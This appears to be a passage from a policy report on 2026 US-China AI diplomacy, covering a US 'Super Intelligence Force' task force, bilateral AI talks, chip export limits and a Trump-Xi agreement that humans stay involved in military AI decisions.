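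The administration has not chosen between the accounts. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that a new task force under the director of national intelligence has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says that the task force commissioned studies at its first meeting on cybersecurity, biological risks, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. But it also says that Trump does not want politics to hold the industry back while America races China.

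#### Talks with China

At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments. Their statements match closely, except that the Chinese one calls the subject AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says Scott Bessent's aims for the talks included preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

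The first aim is the same as Kreps's, but without speeding up the race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the publication by Mitre and colleagues, also recommended such talks, to make peace more attractive to both sides. He advised the side leading in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential to a nervous rival.

Graylin compares the AI competition between America and China to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. He thinks America is chasing superintelligence by itself while China collects the smaller, reliable gains of adoption. The comparison assumes that one country cannot reach superintelligence alone, which the AGI-centred account denies. It works better for safety, because a careful country would still be exposed to a careless one's AI.

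Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the new rules are meant to stop Chinese firms using American chips through data centres in other countries. Bessent said American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against cyberattacks that use Chinese models, which is a reason to want a lead even if AGI is decades away.

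Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Of the measures of 2026, this agreement most directly addresses the danger that armed forces will give up control by adopting AI.

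The value of such an agreement depends on what counts as human involvement. In Bessent's version, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. Under that wording, one general could approve a bombing campaign and let AI choose thousands of targets without either government breaking its word. A stronger agreement would specify which decisions within an operation need a person, how long that person must have to make them, and how either side could check that the other was complying.
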